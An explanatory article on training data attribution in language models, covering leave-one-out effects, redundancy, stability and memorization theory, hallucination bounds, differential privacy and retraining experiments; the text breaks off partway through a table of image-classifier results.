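# Does a language model's answer rest on one training example or on a broad pattern?

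## What it means for an answer to rest on one training example

A large language model is a program that answers questions by predicting text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a collection of documents largely from the web. When a model names a painter's birthplace, the answer may come from a single page that mentioned it or from hundreds of pages that agree. The answer reads the same in both cases. Researchers try to tell them apart with training data attribution, which is any method that scores training examples by their effect on a given output.

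Developers usually build a model in two stages. During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. An optimization procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) treats fine-tuning as a way to draw out what the model learned in pretraining. That is roughly right for most factual answers, though fine-tuning data can also contain facts that weren't in the pretraining data.

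During training, every document adjusts the same weights. The finished model contains only the combined result of these adjustments, with no record of which document each fact came from. A page's author or web address affects the weights only if it appears in the text the model had to predict.

Developers could train models to identify the document behind an answer. Khalifa and colleagues attached an identifier to each of 100,000 synthetic documents about fictitious people, continued pretraining an existing model on them, and fine-tuned it to give an identifier with each answer. The model could then name the right document reasonably well, even for documents that the fine-tuning examples had not covered. But each fact appeared in exactly one document, so the experiment did not test facts that many documents share.

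Ordinary models get no such training, and a citation they produce from memory is a prediction like the rest of their output. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects earlier measurements of citation errors, including fabrication rates of 86% in one study and up to 91.4% in another, and wrong attributions for 24–46% of the references that did exist. Those studies date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may well do better. But even a real and relevant reference wouldn't show that the answer rests on that document, since a document can support an answer that the model would have given without it.

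### The question as a counterfactual

The usual way to make the question exact is to ask whether the model would still give the same answer if one particular example had been left out of its training data.

A training example is one unit of training data, usually a document or a fixed-length sequence of text. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists studies that work with single tokens, samples, groups of samples and whole domains, so "one example" can mean very different amounts of text. A sequence can also contain several documents, because developers commonly pack them together to make full use of the hardware.

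Write $D$ for the training set, $x$ for one example in it, $q$ for the question and $a$ for the answer. The leave-one-out effect of $x$ is the change in the model's output when someone removes $x$ and trains the model again:

$$\text{effect}(x) = p_{D}(a \mid q) - p_{D \setminus x}(a \mid q)$$

The first term is the probability of the answer from a model trained on everything, and the second is its probability from a model trained on everything except $x$. If the effect is nearly as large as the first term, removing $x$ makes the answer very unlikely. If the effect is near zero, removing $x$ alone makes almost no difference. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd, traces the idea to regression diagnostics from 1982 and uses the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts, instead of the probability.

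Two models trained on exactly the same data still differ, because training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. This seed noise can easily exceed the effect of one document, so the formula needs to be averaged over many training runs. According to the survey, the number of models needed grows with the inverse square of the error, so halving the error takes four times as many. This is feasible for small models but not for large ones, so much of the practical work relies on influence functions, formulas that estimate the leave-one-out effect from gradients without retraining.

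Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, apply the same comparison to the training document itself. They measure how accurately models predict a document's text when it was in their training data and when it was not. A large gap means memorization in a strict sense, where a model predicts the document well only because it was trained on that document.

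An answer's support is the set of training examples it depends on. Its data support size is the smallest number of those examples whose removal changes the answer. Support is narrow if that number is one or a few, and broad if it is large. An answer is stable if small changes to the training data don't change it.

### A counting example

An imaginary model could answer questions about birthplaces by counting documents. It would give each town a probability equal to the share of relevant documents that name it.

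Suppose only one document in the corpus names the painter's birthplace, and it says Leeds. The share for Leeds is 1/1. Deleting that document empties the tally and removes the answer, so the data support size is 1.

Suppose instead that 200 documents name a birthplace and 180 of them say Leeds. Deleting one of the 180 lowers Leeds's share from 180/200, or 0.900, to 179/199, or about 0.8995. The leave-one-out effect is roughly 0.0005, and the answer is still Leeds. If the other 20 documents all name the same rival town, changing the answer would require deleting 161 of the Leeds documents, since deleting 160 only produces a tie. It would take more deletions if the 20 disagree among themselves.

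Both versions of the model answer "Leeds". The version that relies on one document gives the answer a higher probability, because no other document contradicts it.

Real language models only roughly follow this tally. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A pure tally would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (adjustable weights) gave it 59.0%. This result comes from a single-author preprint about small models, and the smaller models in the experiment did not favor the correct solution. It still suggests that the form of the competing claims matters as well as their number, and that the tally is a first approximation at best.

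### Redundancy, or why deleting one document can mislead

Now suppose two identical documents name Leeds and no other document names a town. Deleting either one leaves the share at 1/1, but deleting both removes the answer.

Each of the two documents has a leave-one-out effect of exactly zero, compared with 0.0005 in the case with 180 agreeing documents. A test that removes one document at a time would therefore rank the two-document answer as sturdier. But the data support size is 2 for the two-document answer and at least 161 for the 180-document answer.

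Training examples are redundant when several carry the same information, so that removing any one changes little. The clearest case is exact copies, but examples can also be redundant without matching word for word. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for documents that convey one fact in different wording, such as dozens of articles stating that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. Redundancy makes it hard to pay for data by its contribution. In an example from *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024), two copyright owners hold nearly identical data, and both get a leave-one-out score close to zero, however important that data is to the model.

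Deletion tests whether an example is necessary. Either copy of the Leeds document is enough to teach the model the birthplace, so neither is necessary while the other remains. Deleting related examples together is one way around this problem. The survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd reports that a coherent group's effect is often larger than the sum of its members' separate effects. The two copies are the extreme case, because deleting either one alone has no effect, but deleting both removes the answer.

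Another way to assign credit is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing joint credit. It adds the examples one at a time, credits each with the difference it makes when added, and averages that credit over all possible orders. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) works this out for an idealized case in which a topic counts as covered once at least one of its $m$ examples is present. When a topic has two or more examples, leave-one-out gives each of them zero, while the Shapley value gives each $1/m$ of the topic's weight. Each of the two Leeds documents would therefore get a half, and each of 180 unanimous documents would get 1/180, which again distinguishes the narrow case from the broad one. An exact calculation is impractical because it needs a trained model for every possible subset of the data, and 200 documents already have about $10^{60}$ subsets.

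### Frequency, dependence and generalization

The number of times a claim appears in the corpus is a useful but imperfect measure of its support. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, from early in pretraining and across languages. *LMEnt* (2025) also found that models recalled frequent facts better overall, but the models learned some facts that appeared ten times or fewer and lost some that appeared more than a thousand times.

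A text can appear often in the training data even if removing one appearance would barely change the model's output. Zhang and colleagues measured both frequency and this dependence on about two million news articles, using models of roughly 112 million parameters. Their counterfactual memorization score is how much higher the models' accuracy on a text is when the text is in the training data. Among the roughly 38,000 articles with at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between this score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39, so the models tended to depend less on any one copy of a text that recurred more often. A formulaic notice about new stock options scored about 0.04, while a news item in all capital letters scored 0.65, a difference in accuracy of 65 percentage points.

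Finding a sentence in the corpus that matches the answer doesn't show that the answer depended on that sentence. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) describes a classifier that is given an exact copy of one of its training examples. Removing that example from the training data may barely change the prediction, while removing a different-class example that helps set the boundary between the classes can change it a lot.

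A model can also answer correctly when no document states the answer. For example, documents might mention that the painter's parents kept a shop in Leeds and that the painter went to school there. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out that text about other facts may carry enough information for a correct answer or a good guess. This is generalization, and searching the corpus for the claim itself would miss the supporting text.

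How far a model generalizes in this way seems to depend on its size and on the type of question. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* reasons that if a model spliced its answers together from training passages, the most influential passages should express nearly the same thoughts as the answers. Anthropic estimated influence in models from 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The top passages often shared little more than a string of words with the smallest model's output, but they shared the theme of the largest model's output. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models rely less on individual documents when they reason through a mathematical problem than when they state a fact. Both findings depend on the accuracy of the influence estimates. Even when a model generalizes, it may not be drawing on many examples,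 because it could in principle learn a rule from one manual and apply it to cases the manual never mentions.

### Rewording and live search

Rewording a question doesn't test whether the answer would change if the training data changed, though the two are easily confused. Asking a question in ten different ways tests one trained model on ten inputs, with the same training data behind all of them. The model may give the same answer all ten times because it thoroughly learned a claim from a single document, and it may fail on an odd phrasing even when hundreds of documents support the answer.

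Many assistants fetch web pages when the user asks a question and place the text in the model's input. Because the source is then outside the weights, its influence is easy to test by removing the page and asking again. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) does this by sampling four fresh answers without a given piece of information and checking how often the original answer comes back. Under this test, a page that only reinforces what the model would have answered anyway counts as having no influence. A link beneath an answer therefore doesn't prove that the page influenced it. Khalifa and colleagues likewise object that retrieval systems don't guarantee that the model relies on the text they supply. The reader can at least open the page, which isn't possible for a document that survives only as a change in the weights.

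### What it has to do with trust

An answer with narrow support is about as reliable as the one or few documents behind it, and the reader doesn't know which documents those are. A typo or a joke that reads like a plain statement can determine the answer. Someone may also have written the document to influence the answer. In data poisoning, an attacker crafts training examples to have a large influence on average across training runs, which differ in their random details.

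Whether an answer rests on one training example also matters for privacy and copying. If a model can produce a person's phone number only because one page contained it, the model can expose that person's data to strangers. Zhang and colleagues recount that researchers have extracted phone numbers and usernames from language models, but they add that such extraction mostly turns up strings that occur often in the training data. A verbatim passage in an output is therefore not enough to show that the output rests on one example, since the corpus may have contained the passage hundreds of times.

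Users can't tell from an answer whether it rests on one example or a broad pattern, and knowing would tell them only so much, because many training examples can share the same mistake. Krestnikov's models shifted probability away from random errors. But when the wrong solutions all followed one systematic false rule, the correct ones got 48.8% at the largest of the original model sizes, and 49.3% after a correction for length, almost exactly what a tally of the training examples would give. (The models did shift somewhat away from one false rule of a different design.) A popular misconception is more like the systematic rule than like random errors.

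Broad support for an answer can also come from a single source that was copied many times. A document is an independent source if its claim was not copied from another document in the corpus. The 180 documents that name Leeds might all trace back to one careless encyclopedia entry. The deletion test can't detect this because it removes a document from the training set but not its copies, so removing the original entry would still leave 179 documents that name Leeds.

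The opposite mistake is to dismiss an answer because it rests on only one document. For an obscure painter, that document may be the transcript of a parish register. Without that transcript in its training data, the model would not give the answer, but the answer could still be correct where the 180 documents are wrong.

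## What theory says about rare examples and stable models

Learning theorists studied the effect of deleting one example long before large language models existed. Some of their results show that learners that depend little on any single example do about as well on new cases as on their training data. Others show that when rare cases make up a large part of the data, the most accurate learner has to depend on single examples.

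### Uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, defined what it means for a learner to be stable. A learner has uniform stability $\beta$ if removing one example $x$ from a training set $D$ of $n$ examples never changes the loss on any case $z$ by more than $\beta$:

$$|\ell(A_D, z) - \ell(A_{D \setminus x}, z)| \le \beta$$

Here $A_D$ is the model that the learner produces from $D$, and $\ell$ is the loss. The inequality has to hold for every training set, every deleted example and every case, so $\beta$ is an upper bound on the leave-one-out effect, measured in loss. Because $\beta$ describes the whole training procedure, a single answer can be stable even if the procedure isn't.

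A model has already adjusted to the examples it trained on, so its training error is usually lower than its error on new ones. A small $\beta$ limits this gap. Replacing one training example with a fresh one from the same source changes the loss on any case by at most $2\beta$, because removing the old example and adding the new one each change it by at most $\beta$. The model's loss on the fresh example is therefore within $2\beta$ of what it would have been after training on it, so the expected gap between true error and training error is at most $2\beta$.

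No single example can move that gap far, so an unlucky sample rarely pushes it much above its average. Bousquet and Elisseeff combine these points into a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\gamma$:

$$R \le R_{\text{train}} + 2\beta + (4n\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

$R$ is the true error, $R_{\text{train}}$ is the training error and $M$ is the largest possible loss. Suppose $n$ is 10,000, $M$ is 1 and the required confidence is 95%. If $\beta$ is 1/10,000, the true error is at most about 6 percentage points above the training error. If $\beta$ is 1/100, the last term alone is close to 5, so the bound is useless because the error can't exceed 1. The bound helps only when $\beta$ shrinks about as fast as $1/n$.

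Learners that penalize complexity can meet this standard. For a large family of them, $\beta$ is at most a constant divided by $\lambda n$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. But these learners do not fit some of their training examples. A learner that only minimizes its training error is not stable in this sense.

The nearest-neighbor rule, which copies its answer from the most similar training example, also fails the test. Deleting a given example changes the rule's answer to a random question with probability at most $1/n$. But the answer can change completely if the deleted example was the question's nearest neighbor, and uniform stability is defined by that worst case. Language models may well resemble this rule on obscure facts. Deleting the only page about a minor painter would change almost nothing except the answers about that painter.

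A stable learner can still be wrong. A learner that ignores its training data and always answers "London" has a $\beta$ of zero, and it does as badly on new questions as on the ones in its training data.

### Why accurate learners memorize rare examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, starts from an observation that fits badly with this theory. Deep learning classifiers typically fitted 95–100% of their training examples, including mislabeled ones, while often getting only 50–80% of new examples right. They were memorizing a great deal, and they were also the best classifiers available. Feldman's explanation is that the main obstacle to accuracy is a shortage of data about rare cases. The argument has five steps:

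1. Data come from many subpopulations, such as particular bird species photographed from particular angles. A few of these are common and a great many are rare, so their frequencies have a long tail.
2. The learner doesn't know the frequencies in advance, and it often can't classify members of a subpopulation until it has seen at least one.
3. In a sample of $n$ examples, some subpopulations turn up exactly once. Their only example is a singleton.
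4. A singleton may come from a subpopulation so rare that it will practically never turn up again, and then memorizing it brings no real benefit. But it may also come from one with a frequency of around $1/n$, and then memorizing it improves accuracy on later members.
5. A single example isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so a learner can only get the benefit by memorizing singletons in general.

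The cost of not memorizing depends on how much of the data has a frequency near $1/n$. In its simplest form, the theorem is

$$\text{error} \ge \text{opt} + \tau \cdot (\text{expected number of singletons the model gets wrong})$$

where opt is the lowest error that any learner could reach, and $\tau$ is the expected true frequency of an item that appeared once in the sample. If $\alpha$ stands for the unknown frequency of an item, then

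$$\tau = \frac{\mathbf{E}[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbf{E}[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

The factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$ is proportional to the chance that an item of frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once. So $\tau$ is an average of $\alpha$ that gives more weight to the frequencies most likely to produce items that appear once.

Feldman works this out for 50,000 possible items and 50,000 training examples, where the frequency of the $i$-th most common item is proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the training examples are then singletons, and $\tau$ is about $0.47/n$. Multiplying the number of singletons, $0.17n$, by $\tau$ shows that items seen once will make up around 8% of future cases. A learner that doesn't fit the singletons and guesses among ten equally common labels gets a tenth of those cases right, so its extra error is roughly the 7 percentage points that Feldman reports.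 Even the best possible learner has an error of about 15% here, because it has to guess on items it never saw.

Fitting a singleton only counts as memorization if the model couldn't have predicted its label from the other examples. Feldman scores this by how much leaving the example out of training lowers the probability that the model predicts its label. Zhang and colleagues make the same comparison for text. A label counts as memorized if its score is above a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

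The argument extends to wrong labels. If a mislabeled example is the only one of its kind, the learner has no evidence that the label is wrong, and memorizing it is still the best strategy as long as labels are usually right. But if the training set contains many similar examples with the correct label, the learner can infer the correct label from them, and memorizing the wrong one can do harm.

On long-tailed data, then, a learner can't be both nearly optimal and uniformly stable. Deleting a memorized singleton changes the model's answer on that example, which rules out a small $\beta$. The theorems are compatible, because Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that stability is enough to make training error informative, without claiming that low error requires stability. A stable learner on Feldman's data would get many singletons wrong during training and similar cases wrong afterwards, so its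 training error would accurately reflect its mediocre performance on new data.

Feldman built the theory for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas language models produce open-ended text. Feldman and Zhang later ran their deletion experiments on image classifiers. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) claims to be the first test of the theory on language tasks, and a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts studies of language tasks as further support. The survey also cautions that it's unclear how far formal results of this kind apply to typical datasets, and that memorizing can hurt when many labels are wrong.

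*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that models can also combine rare items they have memorized to handle new cases. If that holds for language models, an answer that no document states could still rest on one or two documents.

Arbitrary facts, such as a painter's birthplace, can rarely be inferred from the rest of the corpus. If such a fact appears on only one page, a model that can't rely on any single page won't learn it.

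### Estimating how many facts never appeared

Singletons also let us estimate the probability that the next document will state a fact missing from the corpus. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of singletons divided by the number of documents.

Suppose ten documents each give one person's birthday. Four are about Ana, three are about Ben, and Carla, Dev and Eve have one each. Three of the ten documents are about people who appear only once, so an estimated 30% of future documents will be about someone new.

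The reasoning behind it is a leave-one-out argument. If we set aside one of the ten documents and treat it as new, it is about someone new only if none of the other nine covers the same person. That is true of three of the ten, the documents about Carla, Dev and Eve, so it's reasonable to expect about the same share of future documents to be about someone new.

Three of the five people appear only once, but the estimate is 30%, not 60%, because the denominator is the number of documents rather than people.

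Ten documents are far too few for a reliable figure. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) relies on a guarantee for larger samples. Under that guarantee, an estimate from a million independent draws has a 99% probability of being within about 0.6 percentage points of the true value. Web documents aren't independent draws, though. If someone copied each of the ten documents once, no singletons would remain and the estimate would fall to zero, although the corpus would still cover the same people.

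### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to derive a lower bound on how often a language model produces false statements. The bound concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule or pattern in the data. One of their examples is what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, where, and why. They assume that the training documents are independent draws from a fixed distribution, that every document is true and contains at most one such fact, and that the model generates text without a prompt.

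The bound also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur in natural text with that same frequency on average.

Suppose the singleton rate is 20%. Then about 20% of the statements in new natural text would be facts that the training data lacked. Facts in the training data would account for only the other 80%, so a calibrated model has to spread about 20% of its probability over statements that weren't in its training data. Among those statements, false ones vastly outnumber true ones and the model can't distinguish them, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

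In its simplest version, the bound holds with probability at least 99% over the choice of training data:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \cdot |\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The third term is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. This version also assumes regularity, meaning that all unseen statements have, on average, the same chance of being true.

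If half of all posts about people's lunches stated something that appeared nowhere else, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it described. Most article titles, however, appear in several places, such as bibliographies and their authors' web pages. Kalai and Vempala conclude that models are not statistically bound to hallucinate facts that tend to appear more than once. The fabricated citations that Huang and colleagues collected therefore need another explanation, such as a model's limited capacity.

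### The bound for questions and answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". The *Nature* paper's supplement gives a full proof. The theorem needs these conditions:

- Each question has one correct answer, which chance picks uniformly from a set of possible answers, independently of every other question.
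- The training data consist of $n$ questions with responses. Some responses are "I don't know", but none is wrong.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- The model later faces questions from the same distribution as the training questions.

A singleton is now a question with exactly one training example that answers it. The singleton rate $s$ is the number of singletons divided by $n$. Let $W$ be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and let $c$ be the model's miscalibration. With probability at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

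$$\text{error} \ge s - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{35 + 6\ln n}{\sqrt{n}} - c$$

The quantity $c$ is calculated from all the answers to which the model gives a probability above $1/W$. It is the absolute difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof turns the language model into a classifier that labels an answer valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/W$. The classifier's test set is half correct answers and half random wrong answers. The correct answer to an unseen question is random, and the training data contain no information about it, so the classifier can do no better than a coin toss on those questions. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's. The model's error rate is therefore at least about as large as the share of unseen questions, which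 the singleton rate estimates.

Suppose that 20% of the training examples in a birthday collection are singletons. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points. The third term depends heavily on $n$. With a million training examples it is 11.8 points, and a perfectly calibrated model must have an error rate of at least 7.7%. With 100 million examples it falls to 1.5 points, and the minimum error rises to 18.0%. If that model's miscalibration were 5 points, the minimum would drop to 13.0%. For a calibrated model, the minimum approaches roughly 20% as the training set becomes very large.

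Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is close to the best possible. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, one perfectly calibrated learner has an error rate of at most about 20.1%.

This learner memorizes every answer in the training data, including the singletons, and repeats them all correctly. When no training example answered a question, it says "I don't know" at the usual rate and otherwise picks a date at random. All of its errors therefore concern people whose birthdays were missing from the training data. The singletons serve only to estimate the size of that group, so the theorem doesn't imply that a model will get a fact wrong because the fact appeared once.

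A real model may still fail to learn a birthday from one mention, but that failure would come from training rather than from the bound. The harder problem for readers is that an invented birthday, for a person no document describes, looks exactly like a correct one based on a single page.

The theorem applies to calibrated models, which pretraining tends to produce. If a simple rescaling of a model's probabilities would improve calibration in the sense used here, it would also lower the loss, so training favors that adjustment. Later training can undo this calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. A model that repeated known answers and otherwise said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because most popular benchmarks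 give no credit for admitting ignorance.

### Experiments that vary the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the singleton rate and calibration to test whether hallucination changes as the bound suggests. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each training example listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They trained each model on 10,000 examples and controlled how often examples repeated.

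As the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%, half as steeply as you would expect from the singleton term alone. This is still consistent with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate.

Miao and Kearns then changed calibration while holding the singleton rate fixed. They gave extra weight to a subset of the lines, which made the model overconfident about them. In some cases, extra weight on about 6% of the lines halved the hallucination rate.

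For a more realistic test, they fine-tuned four pretrained language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on synthetic biographies. Each biography gave a person's name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower rates made the models learn faster and hallucinate less.

At a singleton rate of 27.65%, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the biographies ten times during the last third of training. The smallest model, T5-Small, then hallucinated roughly 40% less when it wrote freely. Its error rate on direct prompts, such as an unfinished sentence about someone's birthday, ended at about its earlier level. The larger T5 model also improved with late repetition. But in both GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination and early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. Repetition at both stages made little or no difference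 for any of the four models.

These experiments support the direction of the theory better than its exact numbers. Miao and Kearns found that the size of each effect varied with the model type and the data, so they didn't treat the bound as a formula for predicting hallucination rates. The models were small and the biographies were formulaic. The researchers acknowledge that the reduction may also have a side effect, since a model trained on some biographies many times may keep returning to them when it writes freely.

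The repetition also added no independent sources, so a model can grow more confident about a fact without any new evidence for it.

### Differential privacy

Developers can limit the influence of single examples in advance by training with differential privacy. This is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one unit of data, such as one training sequence, makes little difference to the probability of any outcome. A training procedure $A$ has the guarantee with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for every training set $D$, every unit $x$ in it and every set of outcomes $O$,

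$$P[A(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot P[A(D \setminus x) \in O] + \delta$$

and the same inequality holds with $D$ and $D \setminus x$ swapped. The probabilities cover the randomness of training, so the definition already allows for seed noise. The guarantee extends to anything that users do with the finished model, including asking it questions. The parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how much the odds can shift, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions, which developers usually set far below one in a million.

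With $\varepsilon = 2$, the multiplier $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 7.4. If a model trained without a certain sequence would produce some output with probability 1%, adding the sequence to the training data can raise that probability to at most about 7.4%, plus $\delta$. The probability of producing a particular phone number can likewise rise from one in a million to at most about 7.4 in a million, plus $\delta$.

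The guarantee is much looser for outputs that were already fairly likely. Leaving $\delta$ aside, the two inequalities with $\varepsilon = 2$ still allow one sequence to raise an answer's probability from 12% to 88%. This value therefore gives strong protection to secrets that a model would otherwise almost never produce, but it doesn't rule out a large leave-one-out effect on more likely answers. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the largest possible effect is 0.46, just under the 0.5 that Feldman suggests as a threshold for memorization.

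The guarantee weakens quickly when the same information appears in several units. For $k$ copies the multiplier becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$, and the $\delta$ term grows as well. With $\varepsilon = 2$ and a negligible $\delta$, the ceilings are:

| Copies | Multiplier | Ceiling if the probability is 1% without them | Ceiling if it is one in a million without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 0.0007% |
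| 2 | 55 | 55% | 0.0055% |
| 3 | 403 | practically none | 0.04% |
| 6 | about 163,000 | practically none | 16% |
| 7 | about 1.2 million | practically none | practically none |

These are upper limits on the effect of copies, and the real effect may be far smaller. But they explain why a model with this guarantee can still learn grammar, common facts and anything else that recurs in the data.

The usual method for training a model with differential privacy limits how far any one example can push the weights at each step, then adds random noise. The noise mostly hides any single example's effect, but thousands of examples that push in the same direction have a combined effect much larger than the noise.

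The guarantee can also give a minimum number of training sequences that an answer depends on. Suppose a model would pick someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, if no training sequence mentioned it. With $\varepsilon = 2$, one sequence could raise that chance to at most about 2%, and two could raise it to at most about 15%. If models trained this way gave the correct date 90% of the time, averaged over training runs, the answer would have to depend on at least three sequences. Those could be three copies of one document, so the minimum doesn't count independent sources.

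Feldman's theory predicts that a learner with this protection loses accuracy on the long tail because it can't memorize single examples, and that the loss is greatest for groups with few examples. Earlier work that Feldman cites fits the prediction. On a dataset of house numbers in street photographs, a differentially private classifier reached 82.7% accuracy, against 92.8% for the same model without privacy. On handwritten digits, where examples resemble each other more, accuracy was 98% with privacy and 99.2% without. Other researchers looked at the images that only the private models got wrong and found outliers and unusual examples, such as oddly shaped digits.

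The same limit would prevent a language model from learning from either a prankster's lone web page or the only transcript of a parish register, because the training method can't distinguish accurate text from inaccurate.

### VaultGemma

Google used this method for the whole pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter language model, released in 2025. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), Google trained it on the same data mixture as its Gemma 2 models. The guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with $\varepsilon$ at most 2 and $\delta$ at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. A long document fills several sequences, so the guarantee for the whole document is weaker. A fact that many sequences repeat gets practically no protection.

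To test for memorization, Google gave the model 50 tokens from training documents and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Google detected no memorization. This is good evidence against verbatim copying, but a model can depend on a few documents for a fact without reproducing their wording.

Some developers apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning. *VaultGemma* warns that this can create a false sense of security, because the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. It would not apply to a fact the model picked up from one page during pretraining.

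Full protection still has a cost in accuracy, as the VaultGemma team acknowledges. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared the model with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size without the guarantee, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 from 2019. The measure was FactScore, the percentage of the individual claims in a response that a reference source supports. The average scores on three datasets were:

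| Dataset | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 51.9% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Science | 50.4% | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Pretraining | 26.6% | 22.0% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma scored 5 to 11 percentage points below Gemma 3 on each dataset, and on the science questions it did no better than GPT-2. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, since VaultGemma used data from the Gemma 2 models, which are a generation older than Gemma 3. The averages also combine rare and common facts, so they don't show whether the loss falls mainly on facts with few training examples, as Feldman's theory would predict.

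## Retraining experiments that delete examples

Differential privacy limits how much one training example can affect a model. Researchers can measure the actual effect by retraining the model without the example and comparing the outputs.

Deleting examples one at a time takes a lot of computation, because the model must be retrained many times for each example to average out seed noise. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimate the total at around $n/\sigma^2$ training runs, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each estimate. With 50,000 images and a $\sigma$ of 0.1, that is five million runs. Earlier researchers had tried and failed to find single training images that influenced a classifier of handwritten digits. Such images do exist, but Feldman and Zhang concluded that the direct method can't reliably find them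 with a practical amount of computation, even on a dataset that simple.

### Training on random subsets

Feldman and Zhang instead trained a few thousand models, each on a different random subset of the data. Every example is then in some of the subsets and missing from the others. The influence of a training example $x$ on a test case $z$ is

$$\text{influence}(x, z) = P[\text{correct on } z \mid x \in S] - P[\text{correct on } z \mid x \notin S]$$

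where $S$ is the subset that a model trained on. The memorization score of $x$ is its influence on itself, so $z = x$.

Suppose 2,000 models each train on a random 70% of the images. About 1,400 of them will train on a given photograph and about 600 will not. If 1,260 of the 1,400 and 240 of the 600 classify it correctly, the photograph's memorization score is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

The same 2,000 models can be used to score every other photograph. Whichever photograph is being scored, each of the others is in about 70% of the subsets on both sides of the comparison, so its effect cancels out on average. Feldman and Zhang's error bound is about 0.05 with this many models, regardless of the dataset's size.

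Because each model trains on less data, the score differs slightly from the leave-one-out effect and is better at detecting redundancy. On the full data, the two identical documents that name Leeds each have a leave-one-out effect of zero. On 70% subsets, the other copy is missing 30% of the time, so each document scores 0.3. On 50% subsets each scores 0.5, which is also its Shapley value. Feldman and Zhang describe the score and the Shapley value as closely related, but they can differ. With three copies, each document scores a quarter on 50% subsets, while its Shapley value is a third. With 180 documents that all give the same answer, a random subset practically never excludes the other 179, so each scores about zero.

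### What the image experiments found

Feldman and Zhang applied the method to three image collections, where each training example was one labeled image. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs; 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories; and 4,000 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

About 32% of the ImageNet training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Deleting all of them lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for deleting the same number of random images. The memorized images were a mix of unusual and mislabeled images, which fits the long-tail argument.

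Next they looked for memorized training images that raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points:

| Collection | Test images with such an influence | Share of the test set | Influenced this much by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
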